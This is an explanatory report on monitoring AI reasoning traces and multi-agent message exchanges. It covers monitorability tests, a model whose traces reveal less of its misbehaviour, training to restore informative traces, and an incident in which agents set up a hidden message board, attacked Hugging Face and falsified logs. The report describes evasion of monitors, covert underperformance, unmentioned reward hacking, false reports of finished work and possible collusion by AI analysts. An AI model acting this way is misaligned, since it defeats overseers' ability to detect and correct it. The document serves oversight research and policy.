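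| Same | High | Low, and nobody will need to trace an error | KV caches, with text as a fallback |
| Same | High | Moderate, with occasional review | Caches for intermediate work, and written facts, reasons and doubts for anything that affects the result |
| Same | High | High, or someone must be able to explain the decision | Text; share a cache only if it was computed from text that the receiver also gets in full |

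## Testing whether reasoning and messages stay readable and informative

People can review agents that work in text only while the text stays readable and informative about what the agents are doing. Either property can fail without the other. A's trace could turn into fragments that only A's model can interpret, or it could stay in perfect English and leave out the real reason for A's verdict.

### Three properties and the evidence for each

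Legibility is whether a reader can follow the text. Faithfulness is how closely a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a monitor (a person or model that reads the trace) can detect or predict a given behaviour.

Suppose A's instructions mention that the client hopes to charge a penalty, and this tips A towards counting from the invoice date. A then writes a clear page about the contract's definitions and never mentions the client. The trace is legible but not faithful. A monitor looking for the client's influence would miss it, but one that only had to predict A's verdict would do well. Monitorability therefore depends on the behaviour being monitored and on the monitor.

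| Property | How to test it | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | Ask people to restate the steps, or have a model rate how easy the text is to follow | Whether the steps had anything to do with the answer |
| Faithfulness | Alter the model's internal state or its prompt, and check whether the trace and the answer change together | Whether a monitor would notice a problem |
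| Monitorability | Compare a monitor's verdicts on new cases with what the model actually did | Whether the trace describes how the model reached its answer |

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which evidence for one property was not evidence for another. In the first, open-weight models looked for security flaws in code. The researchers found a direction in one model's internal state that was associated with identifying a flaw. When they neutralised that direction, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, so the reasoning step the model described probably played some part in its answer.

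They then asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade the same model's analyses, and gave the jury the code, the trace, the answer and the correct answer. The jury's grade was exactly right 42% of the time, while grading every analysis as correct would have been right 53% of the time. In one case, the jury accepted the model's false claim that null characters, which mark the end of a string, would make a program reserve too little memory for a copy. The program stops copying at the same character where it stops counting the length, so no overflow occurs. Two human graders agreed with each other much more often than the jury agreed with either of them. The jury was evidently the weak point, so its failure is not evidence that the traces were unfaithful.

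The second experiment added a hint from a supposed authority to factual questions. On a small set of cases, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed. But a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the result doesn't show that the traces helped. Any test of monitoring needs an answer-only baseline like this one.

Li and colleagues want anyone who makes a claim about oversight to name the property they tested, say what text the monitor read, and mark each further step as supported, unsupported or assumed. For example, a reviewer who had read only a vendor's summary of A's reasoning would have to mark the claim that the summary kept A's doubts as assumed.

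### OpenAI's monitorability tests

In December 2025, OpenAI published a broad set of tests by Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*. The difficulty in any such test is knowing what the model really did, and they get round it in three ways:

- **Intervention tests** run the model with and without a change to its prompt, such as a patient's own guess at the diagnosis. If the change alters the answers, a monitor should find signs of its influence in the reasoning.
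- **Process tests** use problems with only a few possible solutions. One asks for the speed of a particle that travels 1,000 metres in an average lifetime of two millionths of a second. Dividing distance by time gives a speed faster than light, so a correct answer requires relativity, and the monitor looks for one of three known routes.
- **Outcome-property tests** use behaviour that the result gives away. If a coding task is impossible and the model's code passes the tests anyway, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should find evidence of it.

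The score multiplies the share of positive cases that the monitor catches (the true positive rate) by the share of negative cases that it clears (the true negative rate). A monitor that catches 90% of cheating runs and clears 80% of honest ones scores

0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.25. Accuracy would be a worse measure, because it depends on how often models misbehave. If one run in a hundred involves cheating, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate but scores 0.

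A monitor can score well and still raise mostly false alarms if cheating is rare. One with both rates at 99% scores 0.98, but if one run in a thousand involves cheating, it will raise about ten false alarms for every cheating run it catches.

Intervention tests need a different true positive rate, because nobody can tell which individual answers the change influenced. Guan and colleagues give the example of a hint on a question with four options. Without the hint, the model picks the hinted option 25% of the time, and with it 85%. The hint must therefore account for at least

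(0.85 − 0.25) ÷ 0.85 = 71%

of the hinted answers, and a monitor that flags at least this share gets full credit. In their example the true share is 94%, because the model follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses. A monitor could thus miss a quarter of the influenced answers without losing any marks.

Guan and colleagues tested GPT-5 Thinking as a monitor with three levels of access. It did much better reading only the trace than reading only the actions and final answers, and best reading everything. Longer traces were generally easier to monitor. A small model that reasoned at length could match a larger model's ability and be easier to monitor, though this took more compute. Asking the model follow-up questions also helped. The comparison between companies is less reliable, since an OpenAI monitor may read OpenAI models' traces more easily than other companies' traces.

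The clearest failures came in tasks where the model's tools didn't work and it could lie about having finished. Such a lie takes no planning, so the trace may contain nothing suspicious. Agents have many chances to lie this way in messages to each other. If a subagent reports "I checked the payment records" without having opened them, its trace may not reveal the lie, but a log of its actions would.

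### Traces that readers can't follow

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) examined traces from 14 reasoning models. Many contained passages that neither people nor other models could easily follow, although the final answers were readable. When a model had to answer using only the legible parts of its trace, accuracy fell by 53%.

This suggests that the strange passages helped the model answer correctly. But deleting text can also lower accuracy by breaking up the argument, and von Recum and colleagues found that even a paraphrase can lower it. So the right comparison is with deleting the same amount of legible text. Jose also found no link between legibility and accuracy across repeated attempts at the same question, which counts against the idea that models need illegible text to succeed.

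OpenAI's tests account for odd text only indirectly. The score falls if the text hides something a monitor needs, but stays the same if it only makes the trace unpleasant to read. A reviewer who has to explain a decision to a customer or a court may need a legible trace as well as a good score, because the fact that the monitor raised no alarm doesn't explain why B recommended a penalty.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

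In March 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning traces, for instance when told to avoid certain words. This gave reason to think that models couldn't easily evade a monitor that reads their traces. Larger models had somewhat more control, but more training after pretraining and longer reasoning both reduced it.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September, broke this pattern. According to OpenAI's system card, the safety report it publishes with a model, Astra's traces revealed less about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. When traces were between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed instructions on how to write them 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of such traces, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%.

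The system card also describes tests in which Astra had a reason to avoid detection:

- When Astra knew that a monitor was reading its trace and the task involved sabotage, it shortened its trace more than usual and sometimes evaded monitors that saw nothing else.
- If told to underperform on a test without getting caught, it could do so. OpenAI concluded that it would probably not reliably catch a model that chose to do this covertly.
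- Astra could solve extra maths problems alongside its assigned work, but a monitor told to look for irrelevant maths and given full access always noticed.

OpenAI takes the last result as evidence that Astra can't hide reasoning that a task requires, so evasion is mostly limited to misbehaviour simple enough to carry out without written reasoning. That limit may be looser than it sounds, because a trace can help with a harmful task without mentioning the harm. If A were slanting its verdict for the client, it could still write out every date and sum, all of them innocent, and leave out only the decision to slant. Monitors that saw Astra's actions as well as its trace did much better than monitors that saw only the trace, but Astra sometimes evaded both kinds.

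The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra before release and found that it could solve far longer maths tasks without written reasoning than the trend in earlier GPT models suggested. AISI warned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data. It also couldn't complete its tests of Astra as an agent.

The problem probably extends beyond one model. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported for AISI in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make agents monitorable were weakening across the frontier models AISI had tested, some of them faster than it had expected.

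### What caused the decline

The public argument began with Astra's architecture. News reports had described Astra as a looped model, which reuses some of its layers. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reported that safety researchers worried Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. Constantin also noted that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 paper in which Korbak and colleagues asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. Under the EU's code of practice, developers send that report to the European Commission's AI Office.

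Pachocki replied that the architecture wasn't the reason, since Astra's depth was close to that of earlier models. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives three other reasons. Better pretraining lets models do more without writing anything down. Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Their reasoning is also increasingly mixed with talking to people, other AIs and tools.

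The last of these matters most for agents that work together. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish what a model writes in its trace, but it has to supervise what the model sends to others. When an agent alternates between reasoning and sending messages, training on the messages can also affect what it writes in its trace. A model trained to send short, confident reports might learn to reason in short, confident sentences, with fewer of the doubts that a reviewer would want to see.

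Direct training pressure on traces would be a simpler explanation. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an experiment from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, in which training could reward or penalise the trace itself. Over the run, the share of the model's reward hacks (tricks that earn a reward without doing the task) that went unmentioned in its trace rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the trace was hidden from the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that such pressure makes models less likely to mention cheating, but not that OpenAI applied any, which OpenAI denies.

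OpenAI's larger follow-up in November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), studied two proxies for monitorability: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control that reasoning. Some architectural changes and lower perplexity after pretraining increased what models could do without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase their control over it.

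Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token:

perplexity = 2^(average uncertainty in bits per token)

A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Developers work hard to lower perplexity because models with lower perplexity tend to be better at almost everything. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence for a link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning, and calls on all the leading companies to publish their models' perplexity.

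The November study supports Pachocki's view that a model can become harder to monitor just by becoming better at predicting text. But it also found that architecture can matter, though this general effect doesn't show how much Astra's own design contributed. The study also found that reinforcement learning can now improve control over traces, whereas the March results suggested the opposite. OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect. A model that can work without a trace may still write an informative one. Even so, OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more capable.

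If ordinary progress causes much of the problem, developers can't solve it just by avoiding a few bad training practices. They would have to train for monitorability deliberately, or rely more on other evidence, such as actions and internal states.

Outsiders have few ways to follow the trend. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of their test data and scoring code in April (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*), but running the trace tests requires access to raw traces. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* recommends that developers arrange such access for third parties and publish four indicators: how natural the traces are, how faithful they are, how well monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much the traces add to detection. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them covered all four.

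### Training traces to be informative

Rewarding a model whenever a monitor reads its trace correctly can teach the model to write for that monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) instead reward a trace for making the model's own output more predictable, so the reward doesn't depend on a monitor.

For each prompt *x*, the model writes several traces, each followed by an output. The reward for a trace *z* with the output *o* compares the output's probability after that trace with its average probability after all the traces for the prompt:

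reward = log [ *p*(*o* | *x*, *z*) ÷ average of *p*(*o* | *x*, trace) over all traces ] ÷ length of *o*

Suppose A's model writes four traces about the payment. The answer "late" has a probability of 0.9 after two of them and 0.1 after the other two, so the average is 0.5. If the answer is one token long, a trace that leads to "late" with a probability of 0.9 receives a reward of log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.85 bits. The reward would be zero if the probability were 0.5 after every trace. The average reward over many outputs estimates the mutual information between trace and output.

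The method needs no list of bad behaviours. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* explains why with a standard rule. If *O* is the output, *Z* the trace, *X* the prompt, and *Y* any property of the output that a monitor might care about, then

I(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = I(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) + I(*O*; *Z* | *X*, *Y*)

The first term on the right is what the trace reveals about the property, and the second is what it reveals about everything else in the output. Raising the total will often raise the first term, but the total can also rise when a trace becomes more informative about wording and less informative about cheating.

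As safeguards, Anwar and colleagues concentrate training on the least informative traces and penalize the model for changing which outputs follow a given trace. Without the penalty, the model could raise its reward by giving old phrases new private meanings.

They tried the method on three models whose traces researchers had deliberately made worse:

| What had damaged the traces | Before the new training | After it |
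|---|---|---|
| Rewards for short reasoning | Lower ratings for completeness and readability | 56% of the loss recovered on science questions and 24% on AIME, with most of the saving in tokens kept |
| Training to evade a monitor while cheating on code tests | Monitor caught 1.4% of cheating; 86.3% of solutions cheated | Monitor caught 37.4%; 26.6% cheated |
| Documents describing a monitor that punishes concealment | Monitor caught 39.5% of deceptive replies; 55.6% of replies about faulty products denied the fault | Monitor caught 93.1%; 24.5% denied the fault |

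The last row is also relevant to the dispute about Astra. That model learned to obscure its reasoning just from reading about a monitor, without being shown examples or rewarded for it. Training data contains more and more such descriptions.

On the coding test, the version without the penalty would score higher than the full method under the scoring used in OpenAI's tests. It caught 54.5% of cheating and cleared 79.9% of honest solutions, for a score of about 0.44 (0.545 × 0.799). The full method caught 37.4% and cleared 96.1%, for a score of about 0.36. But the version without the penalty wrongly flagged a fifth of honest solutions, compared with 4% for the full method. Most reviewers would prefer the full method where honest work greatly outnumbers cheating.

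The method also helped models whose traces had not been deliberately damaged. On three sets of harmful requests, monitors predicted more accurately from the trace whether a reply would be safe. Traces on ethical questions were more likely to contain a step that changed the answer, but they also became about twice as long.

Much of the improvement came from changes in behaviour. The coding model mostly began writing correct code and describing it accurately, rather than cheating and disclosing it in its traces. This is welcome in this case, but a developer who wanted only clearer traces would need to check what else had changed. Anwar and colleagues also note that they tested the method on controlled examples, so it is not yet known whether it works on naturally occurring failures in stronger agents. The improvement might also be lost with further training.

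A deeper limitation for handovers is that the method rewards a trace for predicting the model's output, not for giving the model's reasons. A trace that contained only the planned answer would score very well. If A leaves its doubt about the amendment out of its message, mentioning the doubt in the trace may not make the message any more predictable, in which case the reward would not train A's model to record it. To preserve what agents leave out of their messages, developers will need a different or additional objective.

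### Shorthand between agents

In September 2026, the company Emergence reported that agents in its simulated societies had developed a shorthand for writing to one another. People may be able to learn to read such shorthand, just as outsiders can learn to read the notes that nurses, pilots and chess players write.

Suppose A and B have handled fifty invoices together, and A now writes "0301 L2d, AMD?". A reviewer who saw only this message would not understand it, but one who had read the earlier exchanges would know that the invoice of 1 March was paid two days late and that an amendment may be missing. The shorthand is harder to read than "the payment was late", but an informed reader learns more from it, including what B most needs to know.

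So a strange-looking message isn't enough to show that people can't understand Emergence's agents, or any others. An investigator could show readers the message alone, then add the earlier exchanges in which the abbreviations arose, and then a glossary. If readers come to predict the agents' behaviour as well as they would from plain English, the shorthand was only unfamiliar. If readers still can't predict it with all this help, even though the agents reliably act on the messages, people have lost access to information that affects what the agents do.

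Investigators can also replace the shorthand with a plain translation and see whether the receiving agent behaves differently. If it does, the translation may have lost something, or its unfamiliar wording may have confused the agent. Ordinary-looking messages can also carry meanings that a human reader doesn't see, which is easier to overlook, so investigators should test them in the same way as odd ones.

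### A test for messages

OpenAI's tests compare what a monitor learns from one model's trace with what it learns from that model's actions. The same approach can show whether people can understand an exchange between two agents. The natural question is whether a reader who sees only the exchange can predict what the receiver will do next:

1. Choose something B might do that leaves a clear record, such as recommending a penalty without opening the contract.
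2. Collect many handovers, some in which B did this and some in which it didn't.
3. Give separate groups of readers different amounts of material, and ask them to predict what B did.
4. Score each group by multiplying its true positive and true negative rates.

Readers should be people as well as models, since a copy of B's model might understand a message that no person could. The test also needs a simple rule for comparison, such as predicting a penalty whenever the message contains the word "late". These results are invented:

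| What readers see | True positive rate | True negative rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the messages | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Everything B read, including files | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Everything B read, and A's trace | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| All of this, and B's trace until just before it acted | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The two traces add to the score for different reasons. B's trace comes between what B read and what it did, so it should help, and a large gain is no cause for alarm. A's trace is different, because B never saw it. If text is the only path between the agents, A's trace can affect B only through what A wrote to B or saved for it. Once a reader has taken in everything B read, A's trace should add nothing:

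I(B's action; A's trace | everything B read) = 0

This holds for an ideal reader. With real readers, a rise from 0.56 to 0.72 means that A's trace helped them understand something they had missed in the messages, or that information reached B by a path the investigator didn't list. The first would happen if the messages used shorthand that A had explained in its trace. The test can't distinguish these explanations, but the random code that the path-tracing procedure plants in A's documents could help find an unlisted path.

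Comparing readers who see only the messages with readers who also see A's trace would be misleading, because the trace might quote a clause from the contract that B had read for itself. The readers who saw the trace would then do better for a reason unrelated to the messages.

Predicting B's behaviour also doesn't reveal what A left out. B may recommend a penalty every time it reads "the payment was late", so a reviewer could predict B perfectly without learning about the amendment A left out. To test for omissions, the investigator can remove an amendment from half of the contracts and ask readers whether A noticed an amendment. Readers who see only the four-word message can do no better than chance. Those who also see A's trace might do very well, and the improvement measures how much oversight depends on text that A never sent.

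When a commercial service hides raw traces, only the vendor and any evaluators it gives access to can run every row of the test. A customer who can read the messages can still run the first two rows. Repeating those rows on the same tasks after each model upgrade would show whether the exchange was becoming harder to follow, provided that the readers and B's range of behaviour stayed much the same.

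## Overseeing the exchanges of many agents

Even if every message is readable, a reviewer may be unable to find out why a group of agents did something, because the reasons may be spread across several agents' contexts, in more text than anyone has time to read. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents wrote to one another for several days in abbreviated English. The outside investigators who studied the exchange had to use other AI agents for most of the reading.

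### Decisions that no single log contains

Suppose A reports that the March payment was late. Agent F counts the buyer's late payments this year, including that one, and reports three. The contract lets the supplier cancel after three late payments, so Agent G drafts the cancellation notice. Only A's trace mentions its doubt about the missing amendment, only F's lists the payments, and only G's contains the cancellation rule. All three traces are readable, and F and G reasoned correctly from what they had, but no trace shows that the cancellation depends on the missing amendment.

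Reid and colleagues call this condition distributed multi-agent state and describe three ways it can prevent a reviewer from finding the cause of an outcome. The record may have gaps. It may be complete but so tangled that the decisive step is hard to pick out. Or there may be no decisive step, because the outcome came from many actions that were each reasonable. Better records help with gaps and tangles, but if no step was decisive, a reviewer can only attribute the outcome to the group. The decisive step in the cancellation was A's omission, but a reviewer who starts from G's notice has to go back through two other agents to find it.

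They also describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace. One agent invented a contact list of 93 people. Another, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a matching name, and later agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A reviewer reading only one of the later logs would have seen an agent sensibly trusting a file in a shared folder. To find the mistake, the reviewer would have needed to know who made the file and what it was based on.

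### Recording and reading an exchange

These cases suggest a procedure:

1. Record every message and shared file with its writer, its readers and the time.
2. Join each message to the traces. Find the action that wrote it in the sender's transcript, and the point where it entered each reader's context.
3. Draw a random sample of messages and try to trace each one to its writer. The share that nobody can trace is an estimate of how much is missing.
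4. Have AI models summarise the transcripts and flag passages that bear on specific questions.
5. Check by hand. Read flagged passages, some random unflagged ones, and some cases with known answers.

In the cancellation case, an overseer could use the log to trace G's notice back to F's count, and then to A's four words. The join would then take the overseer to the right place in A's trace. It matters that the log records which agents read each message, because a message that no agent opened did not influence any of them.

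The system should label each message with its writer's identity, since an agent can put any name in the message itself. On the July message board, one agent accidentally posted as another. Agents there then began signing messages cryptographically, and 19 of them had signed 429 messages by the end of 13 July. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

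A developer who builds this logging in advance can complete the first two steps with little extra work, whereas the investigators of the July incident had to reconstruct them afterwards.

### Twelve hundred agents on one message board

To test models on cybersecurity tasks, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Many were unintentionally given impossible tasks. Some agents noticed that they shared a software cache with others and could leave messages there as folder names. About 700 of the 1,200 agents that used the cache as a message board later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

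OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research's chief scientist to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days at OpenAI's offices. They had a copy of the board, about 1,300 transcripts with raw traces, and free use of OpenAI's models, and they used about $400,000 worth. Their report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's own is 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

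The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. The copy of the board held about 1.2 million entries. Roughly 63,000 were ordinary messages, and over a million were fragments of roughly 5,900 files. Most of the files were compressed archives, so they looked like random letters until someone reassembled and decoded them. The investigators decoded 4,489 and examined far fewer.

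The messages were strings of abbreviations joined by underscores, and outsiders found them hard to interpret. Other agents often seemed to understand them at once, perhaps because they ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks. The investigators at first took "PHASEONE" to be a phase of some large project. They therefore missed the agent that coordinated much of the work until their third visit, when they learned that "PHASEONE" was an agent's name and usually meant that agent. It sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it.

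Traces could show what the messages left out. One agent considered emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and asked the others for consent or a veto. Another reasoned that the email would be social engineering and vetoed it. The first agent noted the veto and did not send the email. The request was on the board, the ethical reasoning was in the second agent's trace, and the veto's effect was in the first agent's trace, so a reviewer with only one of these records could not have explained why the email was not sent.

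### Tracing messages to their writers

The investigators' first set of transcripts was very incomplete. OpenAI had chosen about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues then took 100 random messages from the board and found that 15 concerned the attack, but they could trace only three of those to a writer in their transcripts. OpenAI searched in more detail and found six of the 15. When OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 attack-related messages, it traced a quarter of them.

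OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some already in the first set, selected with a simple text search for the board's name. This kind of rule is easier to check than a selection based on suspicion, which tends to return the agents someone already suspected. Without the larger set, the investigators would have missed most of the activity related to the attack.

With the larger set, the investigators drew another 100 random messages, excluding files, and had an AI agent search every transcript for the origin of each. It found the exact action that wrote 93 of them. For six more it found the agent but not the action, mostly because a transcript ended early or the agent's software environment had restarted and wiped some of its activity. It found no writer for the last one. The investigators concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the board's messages, and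 that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the activity.

A sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty. For a share *p* estimated from *n* random messages,

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

With *p* = 0.93 and *n* = 100, the standard error is about 0.026, so the true share probably lies between 88% and 98%, which fits the estimate of "a bit over 90%". For the 99 messages traced at least to an agent, an exact calculation gives a lower limit of about 94.6%, so "well over 95%" is likely, but we can't be sure of it from this sample alone.

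This kind of sampling measures coverage but is a poor way to find rare messages. If 50 of the 63,000 messages were crucial, a random sample of 100 would have only an 8% chance of including any of them. The sample also came from only one board. OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the same system, but the investigators did not check that figure carefully. Agents also exchanged some files through outside services, which no sample from the board could reveal.

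To establish who could have learned what from whom, the investigators also needed to know when events happened. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so the investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. They tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered stretches where times were easy to estimate.

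The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol go through each context an agent had worked in, pick out the five most important messages the agent wrote and the ten most important it read, and summarize what surrounded them. Matching the two lists showed who had influenced whom. The model also scored each message an agent read from 1 to 5 by how much it changed what the agent did, and the investigators squared the scores, so that a 5 counted 25 times as much as a 1. Influence measured this way was highly concentrated, though squaring the scores exaggerates the concentration. The resulting database covered about 110,000 messages, more than the board seems to have held, because it included duplicates and messages that agents had tried and failed to post. The database was built from the transcripts, so it could not show which transcripts were missing.

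### Ninety-seven years of reading

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. Assume an average of 3 million, with 0.75 words per token and a reader who manages 250 words a minute:

1,300 × 3,000,000 × 0.75 = 2.925 billion words

2.925 billion ÷ 250 = 11.7 million minutes = 195,000 hours

195,000 ÷ 2,000 hours a year ≈ 97 working years

Reading a single transcript would take 150 hours, so none of the three investigators could have finished one in six days, even without sleeping. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, reading everything would cost almost $10 million, about 24 times what they spent on model use. If two thirds of the text were program output that a reader could skip, 32 years of reading would remain.

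The messages alone are much more manageable. If the 63,000 ordinary messages averaged 30 words, one person could read them in 126 hours, or about three working weeks. But these messages were hard to understand without their context, which is in the transcripts.

AI models can read on this scale. OpenAI eventually let the investigators process up to 400 million tokens a minute, enough to read all the transcripts once in about ten minutes.

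### AI analysts that the investigators did not fully trust

The investigators ran twelve sweeps over the transcripts, each looking for one kind of behaviour, such as helping other agents or deceiving people. GPT-5.6 Sol listed the relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance. Another AI agent then read the highest-rated passages and some random ones, and wrote up what it found. The investigators read selected passages themselves.

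The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, which is about 27 hours of reading at an assumed 400 words a page. The investigators had time to read and use little of the analysis from several sweeps, including those on joint projects and team structures. OpenAI had the same problem with its own agents, on a larger scale.

They also caught the analysts making mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and it described one plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear. Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

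More worryingly, the analysts may have misled the investigators on purpose. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model then reading the evidence, and reading about agents that colluded might have made it more inclined to collude. The investigators noticed no lies but were not confident that they would have noticed them. Agents had also falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts, so even an honest and careful analyst could have reported things that never happened.

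Some findings depend on the analysts much less than others. Anyone with the data can repeat a text search that counts agents, or open a transcript to see whether it contains a traced message. Claims that something rarely happened are harder to check, because an analyst that misses most cases will also report few. One sweep found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did. The conclusion that this was rare is fairly safe, since even ten times as many would be less than 5% of the transcripts. The finding that agents rarely planned to hide from people is weaker, because a few serious cases could matter a great deal.

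An investigator can measure how much a sweep misses by adding transcripts with known answers and counting how many the analyst model finds. A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose each of two analysts misses 20% of cases. If their errors are independent, both miss only 4% of cases, but if they always fail on the same cases, both miss 20%. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. A second analyst should therefore come from another developer where possible, though a company may be reluctant to send its raw traces to a competitor's model.

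### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Effect on the reading load | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer messages | Shortens the exchange but not the traces | Agents may leave out facts that others need |
| Structured messages | Makes messages quicker to sort and omissions easier to see | A form has no field for what its designer didn't expect |
| AI summaries | Reduces years of reading to hours or days | The summariser may miss things, or mislead |
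| Human review of high-stakes decisions only | Fits the work to the number of reviewers | A decision may look routine at every step |

Limiting messages is the least promising of these options by itself. Traces, not messages, account for most of the 97 years, and agents that say less to each other make more decisions on incomplete information. A limit also has to be technically enforced, since OpenAI's agents exchanged messages even though they were supposed to exchange none.

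The case for structured messages is stronger. Reid and colleagues describe an assistant that asks a booking agent for a flight in free text and leaves out the departure airport. The booking agent assumes one and books the wrong flight. With a form, the empty field would make it stop and ask. In the contract case, a required field for missing documents would have prompted A to mention the amendment. Structure also makes an exchange easier to sort. The agents on the July board had developed their own labels for requests, answers and files, and the investigators could classify about 93% of the entries with simple text patterns. Most of those entries were file fragments. But the labels did not help the investigators work out what "PHASEONE" meant.

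At this scale, people can review only high-stakes decisions, because reviewers who must approve too many requests get tired and start trusting the system. Reid and colleagues suggest capping each reviewer's load and adding known errors to the queue to check whether reviewers catch them. But it is hard to decide which decisions are high-stakes. A's verdict on one payment looks routine, so only G's cancellation notice would reach a reviewer. The reviewer could catch the error only by following the notice back to A's trace, which requires the log of writers and readers.

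A reasonable combination is to log every exchange, handle routine handovers with forms that include a space for doubts, and have people review serious decisions along with the messages behind them. AI summaries can cover the rest if people regularly check a random sample.

These measures help only if people act on what reviewers find. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June that OpenAI staff traced to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on OpenAI's report, adds that a team had already seen agents using a message board in late May and did not tell anyone more senior. People had therefore noticed unauthorised communication at least twice before the July board existed.

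OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that its product safeguards would have identified the behaviour as unsafe, and it plans more oversight of whole systems of agents. That should help, but in June people detected a problem and let the work continue. A company could decide in advance to pause a run whenever it finds an unauthorised channel between agents, until someone has explained the channel. It could also give agents a way to report problems, since some agents that considered alerting a human saw no way to do so.

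### What outsiders ask developers to disclose

Most people who depend on this oversight will never see a transcript, so they need developers to tell them how well it works. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, made modest recommendations in an issue brief on chain-of-thought monitorability. The Forum asks developers to create standard tests, publish them, and report the results in model cards "as appropriate". It also asks them to treat monitorability as a key safety feature when choosing algorithms, data and architectures, but allows other considerations to override this.

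The brief does not recommend publishing the traces themselves, because developers would then be under pressure to make them look good. OpenAI gave much the same reason in 2024. The brief's position would still allow developers to show raw traces to a few outside evaluators.

Redwood Research asked for considerably more in September 2026:

- **Architecture.** Companies would regularly report how much hidden reasoning their designs allow, and whether agents exchange internal states, share parts of a KV cache or store memories in a form people can't read. An outside party would verify the report.
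- **Evidence.** About every six months, companies would publish what they know about how monitorable their models are. Outside experts would see the unredacted results and run experiments of their own.
- **Policy.** Companies would explain which designs they consider risky, what evidence would reassure them, and how they weigh performance against monitorability.

The proposal covers internal models as well as released ones, if they are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Including internal models matters because, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, the main driver of the July incident was a research model that the company used only internally. The Forum's recommendation would probably not have produced a report on that model, since model cards normally accompany released models.

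Both proposals include little about messages. Redwood asks companies to test whether models can communicate in ways that are hard to monitor, but the possible experiments it sketches focus mainly on a model's own trace and actions. A developer could fill this gap, without revealing how a model works, by reporting a few figures: how many agents it lets communicate, what share of their messages it can trace to a writer, what share a person or model reviews, and how many planted problems the reviewers catch.

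One objection is that oversight takes too much money and time. Investigating a single incident required $400,000 of model use, many hours of OpenAI researchers' time and three visits. When the investigators first asked for a more complete set of data, OpenAI replied that assembling it would take substantial additional time. But much of the work went into reconstructing who had written what and when, which ordinary logging would have recorded. Regular reviews should therefore take less money and time than this investigation did, though they would have to cover many more models.

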